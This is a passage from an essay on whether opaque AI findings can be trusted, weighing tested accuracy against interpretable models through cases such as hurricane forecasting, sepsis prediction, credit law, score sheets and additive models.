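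Meanwhile, AI has moved closer to the analysis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said AI "coworkers" would not think for analysts but would help draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Drafting a key judgement is hard to separate from thinking about it, so this is the situation McMahon worried about. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the same report as the work of AI alone, but Ellis does not say this in the remarks that Defense One quotes.

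### Researchers who reject AI analysis altogether

Some qualitative researchers, who study material such as interviews and field notes, would object to AI analysis even if they had a complete record of the system's reasoning. In an open letter, 419 of them from 32 countries rejected generative AI for reflexive analysis, a family of methods in which researchers treat their own background and viewpoint as part of the work. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as human practices that need "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the letter, developed reflexive thematic analysis, one of the best-known such methods.

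Glessmer (2026) summarises the letter's three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, people ought to do qualitative research themselves, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The letter presents the last reason as more ethical than methodological.

The methodological argument depends on where themes come from. In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher develops a theme by reading the material many times, writing about it and questioning their own reactions. In the two hundred staff interviews that produced the theme "distrust of management", a researcher who used to work night shifts might notice that the staff joke about managers only when describing nights, and begin to wonder whether the theme is really about being forgotten. In this tradition, that work gives the finding its depth and value. If a model supplies the theme, the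 researcher has skipped the work, and no later explanation can replace it.

This argument would apply to a readable model as much as to an opaque one, so it supports the idea that reasoning matters, but not that making a model more explainable would solve the problem.

Several researchers have replied to the letter. In the Times Higher Education article *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, a commentator objects that the letter rules out AI in every phase of reflexive analysis, whatever the safeguards. The commentator adds that institutions use qualitative research to decide whose experiences count, so a ban on tools also affects who gets heard. The staff interviews illustrate this point, since a researcher with time to read only 40 of the 200 would leave out 160 people. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that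 a complete rejection misunderstands current practice and risks isolating qualitative research.

Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* is the reply that engages most closely with the question of reasoning. Greenhalgh shares the letter's concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She instead asks who has epistemic authority, the standing to decide what the material means, and separates analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. By this test, a researcher who used a model to find every passage about night shifts could keep that authority by developing the theme alone, but would give it up by accepting the model's themes and only tidying the wording.

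No accuracy test could settle this dispute, because even if a model produced the same theme as an experienced researcher, the letter's signatories could still say that only the researcher had done the analysis.

### Understanding in science

Messeri and Crockett (2024) extend the worry to science as a whole, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* that AI tools may lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. For example, a laboratory team that uses an opaque model to choose compounds that kill bacteria may come to feel that it knows why the choices work because they do work. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth. The team may also believe it is exploring every promising idea when it is exploring only those the tool can handle. And it may regard the model as free of any viewpoint, although the model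 reflects its training data and its builders' choices.

They also warn of monocultures, in which many laboratories adopt the same tools and neglect questions and methods that don't suit those tools. Hidden reasoning would make this worse, because a flaw in one widely used model could affect many findings that appear to confirm one another. The border-post problem would then occur across a whole field, and nobody could say how many of the results were independent.

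Messeri and Crockett base their case on earlier research into how people overestimate their own knowledge. They do not measure how often AI has this effect in laboratories, which is a separate question from how often AI-assisted research contains errors. The illusions also do not require an opaque model. A biologist who relies on a statistician may feel the same false sense of understanding, but the biologist can get an explanation from the statistician, which is not possible when nobody in the field knows why a method works. Even so, some findings keep much of their value without an explanation. A compound that safely cures an infection is useful to patients whether or not anyone understands how it works.

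### Where the law requires reasons

In a few areas, the law entitles people to reasons. US lenders, for example, must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not simply tell an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender that cannot work out the reasons for a refusal cannot comply, however accurate its model is.

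Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is close to interpretability as NIST defines it. Article 86 covers people who face a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems. They may ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not describe the model's internal workings, but it must include enough detail about the individual case for the person to understand the decision.

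These duties are not yet fully in effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 13 sets out one of those duties. Article 86 covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

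### Whether opacity is really to blame

Critics of this view can reply that the losses come from poor documentation and weak checking rather than opacity. Human analysis often has the same faults. The CIA (2026) announced in February that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports from the past decade because, by its account, they failed to meet tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. The agency had only just begun to generate reports with AI, so people must have written nearly all of them. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 scale for likelihood. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that analysts often do not follow the rules.

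Another article in The Cipher Brief points out that human reasoning is often lost too, because finished reports usually omit the hypotheses and biases the analyst considered. The article argues that well-designed AI tools could record each of those steps in a log that others can search and audit. If so, a finding made with AI might come with more of its reasoning than one made without it. The log would show what the analyst and the tool did at each stage, although the model's own computation would remain opaque.

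Much of what an analyst needs to know about a tool is not technical. Ellison lists three groups of questions: what kinds of problem the tool can address, whether its training data resemble the data at hand, and what its outputs represent. Good documentation can answer most of these without anyone following the computation. Secrecy is also often a choice. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer note in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* that researchers can use and configure many open models for their own purposes, though the problem of scale remains.

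The objection is strongest for the bus route, the harvest and the border post. If the bus route report showed its calculation, the planner could correct the report without knowing how the model wrote it. The trader could learn a good deal about when to distrust the harvest forecast from tests in years with unusual weather, although these could not cover conditions nobody had thought to test. A list of the documents the AI system had read would show whether its warning was independent of the informant.

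Documentation helps less in the pump and loan cases. The maintenance team can't learn what is causing the failure from a record of the model's inputs and error rates. They might not learn it from a readable model either, because the model could rely on a symptom, such as vibration, that has several possible causes. The refused applicant can correct a false debt if the lender discloses the data it used. But if the data are right and the model has given them unreasonable weight, the applicant needs to know something about how the model reached its answer.

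Record-keeping is also not enough when a system detects a pattern across more data than anyone could read. An agency can log every input and prompt and know the system's error rate, yet still have no argument that a person can check. The British officials faced a version of this problem in their exercise and asked for evidence from another source.

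## The view that tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a model's finding is fully useful if the model has been right often enough, even if nobody can say how it reached the finding. Officials who cannot follow a model's reasoning can still check how often it has been right. On this view, the auditor with the 0.82 invoice should care more about how the system did in validation than about how it works.

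### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London gave the medical version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. These prescriptions are justified by evidence that patients benefit.

A convincing explanation has sometimes done more harm than no explanation. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at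 a higher rate than the comparison group.

London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than theory where knowledge of causes is patchy. If an opaque system detects a disease more reliably than a readable one, choosing the readable one leaves some patients undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". This criticism depends on simpler models being less accurate, which advocates of readable models dispute.

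The comparison with medicines also implies a higher standard of evidence than tested accuracy. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients to the drug at random, so they can attribute a difference in recovery to the drug. An accuracy test only compares outputs with known answers. A system might correctly predict which patients will get worse and still help nobody, because the nurses already knew or because they ignore its alerts. London therefore wants trials that compare AI systems with current care and measure what happens to patients. Regulators would limit each system to the tasks it has passed, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

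London illustrates why the limits matter with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. According to London, the model was right about who dies under normal practice, but nobody had tested it for deciding who needs intensive care. Using it for that decision could have endangered the patients it rated as lower risk, and a good accuracy score on past records would not have revealed the danger.

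Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, direct the charge of lethal prejudice back at those who favour accuracy over interpretability. They argue that the benefit of a medical system depends on how doctors and patients interpret and use its outputs. A more accurate black box that doctors misread or refuse to use could leave patients worse off than a less accurate system that doctors understand. London's trials could settle this for any pair of systems, since they would measure patients' health as well as the model's accuracy.

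### Judging a model by its predictions

The statistician Leo Breiman had made a broader case for prediction almost two decades earlier. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures among people who analyse data. Members of the larger culture, which Breiman estimated to include 98% of statisticians, assume a formula for the process that produced the data, fit it, and draw conclusions from the result. Members of the smaller one treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on new cases. Breiman objected that the larger culture's conclusions are about the formula rather than the process that produced the data. If the formula describes that process poorly, the conclusions may be wrong however clear they are, and the obvious way to judge the formula is to test how well it predicts.

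Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that every patient survived would be wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable a weight people can read, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Its weights indicated that two variables were the most important, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than guessing that every patient survived.

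Breiman then used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on the answer. Nobody can follow that many trees, but the forest was wrong only 12.3% of the time. To find out which variables it relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the errors rose. They rose most for two different variables, and with either one alone the forest was wrong 14.3% of the time. The readable model had given a clear account of the disease, but it had emphasized the wrong variables.

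The sample is so small that the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight patients, so the example illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it. Breiman also wanted to understand opaque models. He advised getting an accurate model first and then trying to understand why it works, and the scrambling test is one way to do that.

Breiman's other argument is that many different models can fit the same data. An analyst who wants to predict something from five of 30 available variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from. Many of the resulting formulas will usually predict almost equally well, but each implies that different variables matter. A reader who sees only the most accurate formula may assume that its variables are the ones that matter, even though the next-best formula would have implied something different.

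The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, objected that Breiman put too much emphasis on prediction, and distinguished models that describe data from models of what causes it. Vibration may predict a pump's failure almost perfectly, for instance, yet padding the pump to stop the vibration might not prevent the failure. The maintenance team could not learn this by testing the predictions, and would have to pad the pump and see whether it still failed.

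### Whether people face a lower standard

Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics often hold AI to a standard they would not apply to people. A judge who explains a sentence cites the offence and the law, not the activity in the judge's brain. People also have limited insight into why they decide as they do, and may sincerely give reasons that had little influence on the decision. London makes a similar point about doctors, who adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses using judgement they often cannot explain. Equally qualified doctors may judge the same patient differently.

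This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of a neural network's computation. It is a weaker reply to a request for the kind of reasons people ordinarily give, which Zerilli and colleagues do not reject. A judge's written reasons are useful even if they misdescribe the judge's thinking, because an appeal court can check them against the evidence and the law. The US intelligence standards rest on the same idea. If a system gives only a score of 0.82, the board has no argument to check and can judge the score only by the system's record.

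Scale also justifies treating models somewhat differently from doctors. A model's systematic error may be repeated in every hospital that buys it, whereas a doctor's mistaken habit harms only that doctor's patients. But a hospital can run a model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon and count its errors, which it cannot do with a doctor. Hurricane forecasters have a complete public record of how often they were right, but few other professionals do.

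### Hurricane forecasts in the 2026 season

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its daily work in late June 2025. It first checked them with its partners, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. A Google DeepMind model has been the most accurate of them at predicting a storm's path. It learned patterns from nearly 20 terabytes of weather data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, whereas conventional models use supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere.

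The company released the model's code and parameters in August 2026, but nobody can fully explain its success. Specialists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, but this model uses data on a coarse grid of 28-kilometre squares. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), how the model does this is an open research question. Forecasters rely on it, but the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry told Meszaros (2026), for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that such models can seem like a "black box" because forecasters don't know why a forecast is right or wrong. The researcher Brian McNoldy said this makes them "a little uncomfortable".

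They can accept the discomfort because the scoring is so thorough. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* sets out the scoring rules. During a storm, the centre issues a forecast every six hours, predicting the storm's position and top wind speed at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares each prediction with the "best track", its reconstruction of the storm from all the available data. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference in top wind speed.

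Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the centre also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For storm tracks, the baseline is a basic statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the history of past storms, but not the present state of the atmosphere. If the baseline's error were 300 nautical miles and the forecast's were 90, the skill would be 70%. When the centre compares models, it scores them on the same set of forecasts, so that leaving out hard cases can't improve a model's score.

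The 2025 results come from the centre's official review, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. The 2026 results come from Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), in which Lowry reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre.

| Season and region | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
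|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind's model slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, about level otherwise |
| 2025, eastern North Pacific | DeepMind's model better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Official forecast among the best at every interval |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind's model better, by up to 30% at five days | About level |

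Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, so the scoring is not fully independent of the model's makers. But the centre publishes a database of its forecast errors, which makes the results easier to check. The 2026 figures end a month before the year's first Atlantic hurricane.

That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, in the western Florida Panhandle, in early October. DeepMind's model had pointed to that area from the start, while conventional models at first predicted the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model did less well on the storm's strength, which the centre's blended forecast predicted more accurately.

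Forecasters still decide which models suit a particular storm and blend their output. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, explained in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that forecasters also use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out a storm's current structure, which a track forecast does not include. They then translate wind speeds and tracks into the hazards people need to prepare for.

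Forecasters also keep the official forecast steady. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth with each new run, and a county cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it at noon, so the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid these swings. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official one moved gradually east. Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Part of the model's lead over the official forecasts may therefore come from the forecasters' choice to keep theirs steady, though the scores do not show how much.

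Weather forecasting suits the argument for tested accuracy unusually well because the outcome arrives within five days and the centre scores failures as well as successes. Predicting a hurricane also does not change its course, whereas the patients with asthma survived partly because doctors expected them to be in danger. Forecasters can also use their record to measure how often two models make the same mistake, which the analysts at the border post could not do with their two warnings.

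Even in storm forecasting, a good record on one task did not carry over to another. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting storm tracks in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than the simple baseline, Local 10 reports. AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are, according to *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). In August the European centre introduced a correction that cut its model's intensity error to about a third in developers' tests on the 2025 storms. Scoring had exposed the fault, but without separate scores for intensity, forecasters might have assumed that a model so good at tracks was good at intensity too.

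### Proofs that a computer has checked

When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Every step is open to inspection, so, unlike in the hurricane case, nobody needs to know how often the system has been right before. A proof that passes is correct whether a person or a model wrote it, even if no person has understood it.

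In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Other researchers can rely on the theorem at once, though they need longer to learn why it is true.

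Human checking does not guarantee that a proof is correct either. The classification of finite simple groups, a major result of twentieth-century algebra, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

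Mathematicians complain about AI mainly because they want more than correct results. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because they also want authors to understand their results. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee allows authors and reviewers to use AI, but it limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

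The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. Nobody can tell from the list how many authors understand their papers, and a video can show only that one author can give a reasonable account of the paper. Still, the committee is asking for an explanation, which a proof checker cannot supply. A checked theorem is enough for an engineer who needs to know whether a method is safe to use, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs the idea behind it.

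### Outcomes that come late, rarely or never

Few organisations can check an output as quickly as hurricane forecasters do, or as conclusively as Lean checks a proof. Many rely on tests that other people ran elsewhere. In the late 2010s, hundreds of US hospitals had access to a model from Epic, a maker of medical records software, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was proprietary, and outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

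Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of those with sepsis. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures.

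Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version. Supporters of testing can fairly point out that a test exposed the problem without anyone having to examine how the model worked internally. But doctors had begun using the model on patients before that test. "Tested accuracy" has to mean accuracy where people will use the system, and a buyer often has only the seller's figures.

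Conditions also change after a model has tested well. According to Breiman, the theory behind predictive methods assumes that past and future data come from the same unchanging source. But a supplier who learns which invoices attract attention will start to write different ones. The model may change too. According to Lowry, developers update AI weather models every few months or even weeks, so last season's record may describe a version that forecasters no longer use.

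Rare events pose a different problem because the record grows too slowly. Suppose a vendor claims that its system misses fewer than one coup in 100. A system that missed exactly one in 100 would have about a 5% chance of catching 300 coups in a row (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). Analysts would therefore need roughly 300 coups without a miss to be 95% confident in the claim, which would take decades. Hurricane records are also sparse for some of the most dangerous cases. Cangialosi and colleagues counted 240 official Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but these covered only 13 storms, with 23 episodes of rapid strengthening.

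A bank's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so they can't establish how accurate its lending model is. Suppose the model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default. If 180 of the 300 refused applicants would also have defaulted, the model was right about 845 people. If only 30 would have, it was right about 695. The bank could estimate the number by lending to a random few whom the model rejects, but it would expect to lose money on some of them.

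In a 2026 survey of 300 bank executives, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. In lending, however, a bank may be able to measure performance only on the customers its model approved.

For outputs with no agreed right answer, such as the themes from the staff interviews, an analyst could have people label a sample of passages by hand and use those labels to correct the model's counts. This works only if the people agree on what the passages mean, because otherwise there is no standard for measuring the model's accuracy.

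## The view that models should be simple enough to read

A bank cannot test its lending model on the applicants it refused, but it could check the model's reasoning if the model were short enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models wherever they can, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards.

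### Why an explanation of an opaque model is sometimes wrong

A post-hoc explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the simple model gave the same answer in every case, it could replace the opaque model. Where their answers differ, the simple model misdescribes the opaque one. An explanation that matches 90% of the outputs is wrong about one in ten, and the people who receive it cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

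An explanation can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still be unfaithful to how the model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the system's scores and found that race was a factor in that model, even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation can rely on race even if the original does not. ProPublica's model therefore could not show how COMPAS reached its scores, though this does not settle whether COMPAS was fair to black defendants.

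The argument is less effective against narrower explanations. An engineer might report that an invoice would have scored 0.40 instead of 0.82 if the supplier's bank details had not changed. The engineer could confirm this by running the model again, and the statement can be true without describing the rest of the model. Rudin answers that such statements leave out too much. A lender might tell an applicant that $5,000 less debt would have led to approval, when a better-paid job would have done so too. The lender does not know which of these the applicant could manage more easily.

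### Score sheets and rule lists

A score sheet assigns whole-number points to a few items, adds them up and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have developed hundreds of them. Suppose the auditor's company replaced its opaque invoice model with this sheet:

| Item | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| The supplier's bank details changed in the past month | 2 |
| No purchase order matches the invoice | 1 |
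| The supplier has been on the books for less than a year | 1 |

The logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, gives the probability of fraud:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(points − 3))

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of fraud | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

An invoice matches a purchase order and comes from a supplier that joined six months ago and changed its bank details last week. The invoice scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points, so the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0), or 50%. If the bank details had stayed the same, it would have scored 1 point, for a risk of 12%.

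The auditor can do this on paper and see exactly how much depends on the bank details. An item's effect on the risk still varies from case to case, because each point multiplies the odds of fraud by about 2.7. A missing purchase order raises the risk from 5% to 12% for an invoice with no other points, but from 27% to 50% for one that already has two points.

The sheet also helps the auditor use information that the model lacks. If the supplier's director has confirmed the new account in person, the auditor knows to give two of the three points less weight. Judges who used COMPAS had a harder task, because the system did not consider the seriousness of the current crime and they had to allow for it themselves. Rudin suggests that many may not have known it was left out.

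A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user checks in order. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. For everyone else, it predicts arrest if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three at any age. In all other cases it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

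where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let the program rule out most of them and finish in under a minute.

On records from Broward County, Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which used more than 130 items. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one.

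A readable rule can still be unacceptable. This list plainly treats young men differently from young women, and a court might reject it for that reason. Publishing a model can also help people evade it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises their credit score becomes a better borrower. Her answer doesn't work for the invoice sheet, because a fraudster who knows the items can change the bank details a few months early.

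### Additive models and the asthma pattern

Score sheets lose detail when an input is a quantity, such as age or blood pressure. An additive model instead has a curve for each input. To score a patient, it takes the height of each curve at that patient's value and adds the heights together:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + f₃(temperature) + …

The logistic function then converts the score into a probability. Some additive models also include a few pairs of inputs, which people can view as coloured maps. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one that predicts deaths from pneumonia, built using records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model has 46 curves and 10 maps. Its age curve subtracts about 0.25 from the score for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over.

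The asthma curve lowers the predicted risk, as in London's example, because hospitals gave these patients intensive care. Researchers first noticed the pattern in the mid-1990s, while comparing methods for deciding which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

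The team knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might have rated them as low risk and recommended sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, because people could inspect and change its weights. In doing so, they accepted a lower AUC on one dataset, 0.77 instead of 0.86. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

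The 2015 additive model avoided that sacrifice. On the pneumonia records, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it) and 0.846 for a random forest. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or intensive care explained those patterns too. An expert can delete or redraw the model's curve for one of these conditions without changing the others. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) notes that the original model suits an insurer as it is but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

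The case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a danger that its accuracy score does not show. But people noticed the asthma curve because it contradicted what they knew, and they might easily overlook a misleading curve that looked sensible. The records also cannot show how many people with asthma would have died without intensive care, so whoever redraws the curve has to rely on medical judgement. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not solve the problem, since the new model could learn much the same pattern from wheezing.

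A model in this form can also be hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps of current additive models are often so jagged that specialists cannot check them against what they know. Some experiments have found that simple models did not help their users.

### Models that predict named concepts first

None of these methods suits images, because a curve for the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates whether an image shows named concepts, such as "yellow legs" or "blue wings". A simple weighted sum of those estimates then determines the answer, such as the species of bird.

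Experts or language models usually choose the concepts in advance, and some of their choices are useless. For photographs of skin lesions, for example, language models have proposed "warm to the touch". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead took concepts from an opaque model that had already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, extracted candidate concepts.
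2. The language model GPT-4.1 looked at images that strongly activated each feature, and others that did not, and gave the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marked up to 1,000 images per concept to show whether the concept was present.
4. The researchers trained a new layer to recognise the named concepts, and a simple classifier to turn them into an answer.

The classifier was limited so that, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the evidence for or against each possible answer. The resulting models were more accurate than earlier concept models under the same limit, but less accurate than the opaque models they came from.

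| Task | Opaque model | Concept model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 6.6 |
| 1,000 kinds of everyday image | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |

In return, a user can sometimes find and correct a mistake. The model misdiagnosed one lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the right answer. A dermatologist could have looked at the image, seen no such nests and made the same correction.

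The concept names can be misleading, however, because the estimates may carry information unrelated to them, a problem researchers call leakage. With one earlier method, a bird classifier whose "concepts" were random words was about as accurate as the opaque model. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. The first stage also remains opaque, so the dermatologist can follow how the nests led to the diagnosis but not why the model detected them.

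In the MIT News article *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis said that opaque models "still outperform ours". More research may narrow the gap, but part of the gap may come from the approach itself. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that a concept model can lose accuracy when a task depends heavily on concepts that nobody has named.

### How much accuracy readable models cost

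Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. The argument starts from Breiman's point that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman took as a warning. Rudin calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read, so Rudin takes the variety as a reason to look for one.

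The argument gives reason to expect a good readable model but does not guarantee one. It also depends on how much accuracy a user can give up. A clinic might treat two models as equally good when their accuracy differs by half a percentage point, but the same difference could cost a large bank millions.

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but a readable additive model performed just as well as the black boxes. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues also found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data in *Challenging the performance-interpretability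 trade-off* (2025).

Newer opaque models have changed the comparison. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo, a rating system from chess, in which a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten of every eleven comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings of 99 entries at the end of October 2026, including these four:

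| Model | Can people read it? | Elo | How far the best model's error is below this one's, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | No | 1,411 | 17% |
| EBM, an additive model | Largely | 1,254 | 21% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |

Boosted trees have long been a standard choice for tables. On these ratings, LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, should beat the additive model about 71% of the time, but their average distances from the best result are similar. This is close to what Rudin claimed in 2018. Kumo-Tabular, however, should beat the additive model about 98% of the time. It is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on many other tables, which can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers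 still understand very little about how such models compute their predictions.

An Elo lead reflects how often one model beats another, not by how much. Even the 21% figure can mean a small difference. If an additive model ranks two cases correctly 90% of the time, cutting its errors by 21% would raise that to about 92%. Whether this matters depends on how serious the errors are. The additive entry in the table also blends several models, which makes it harder to read. The best single version had an Elo of 1,220.

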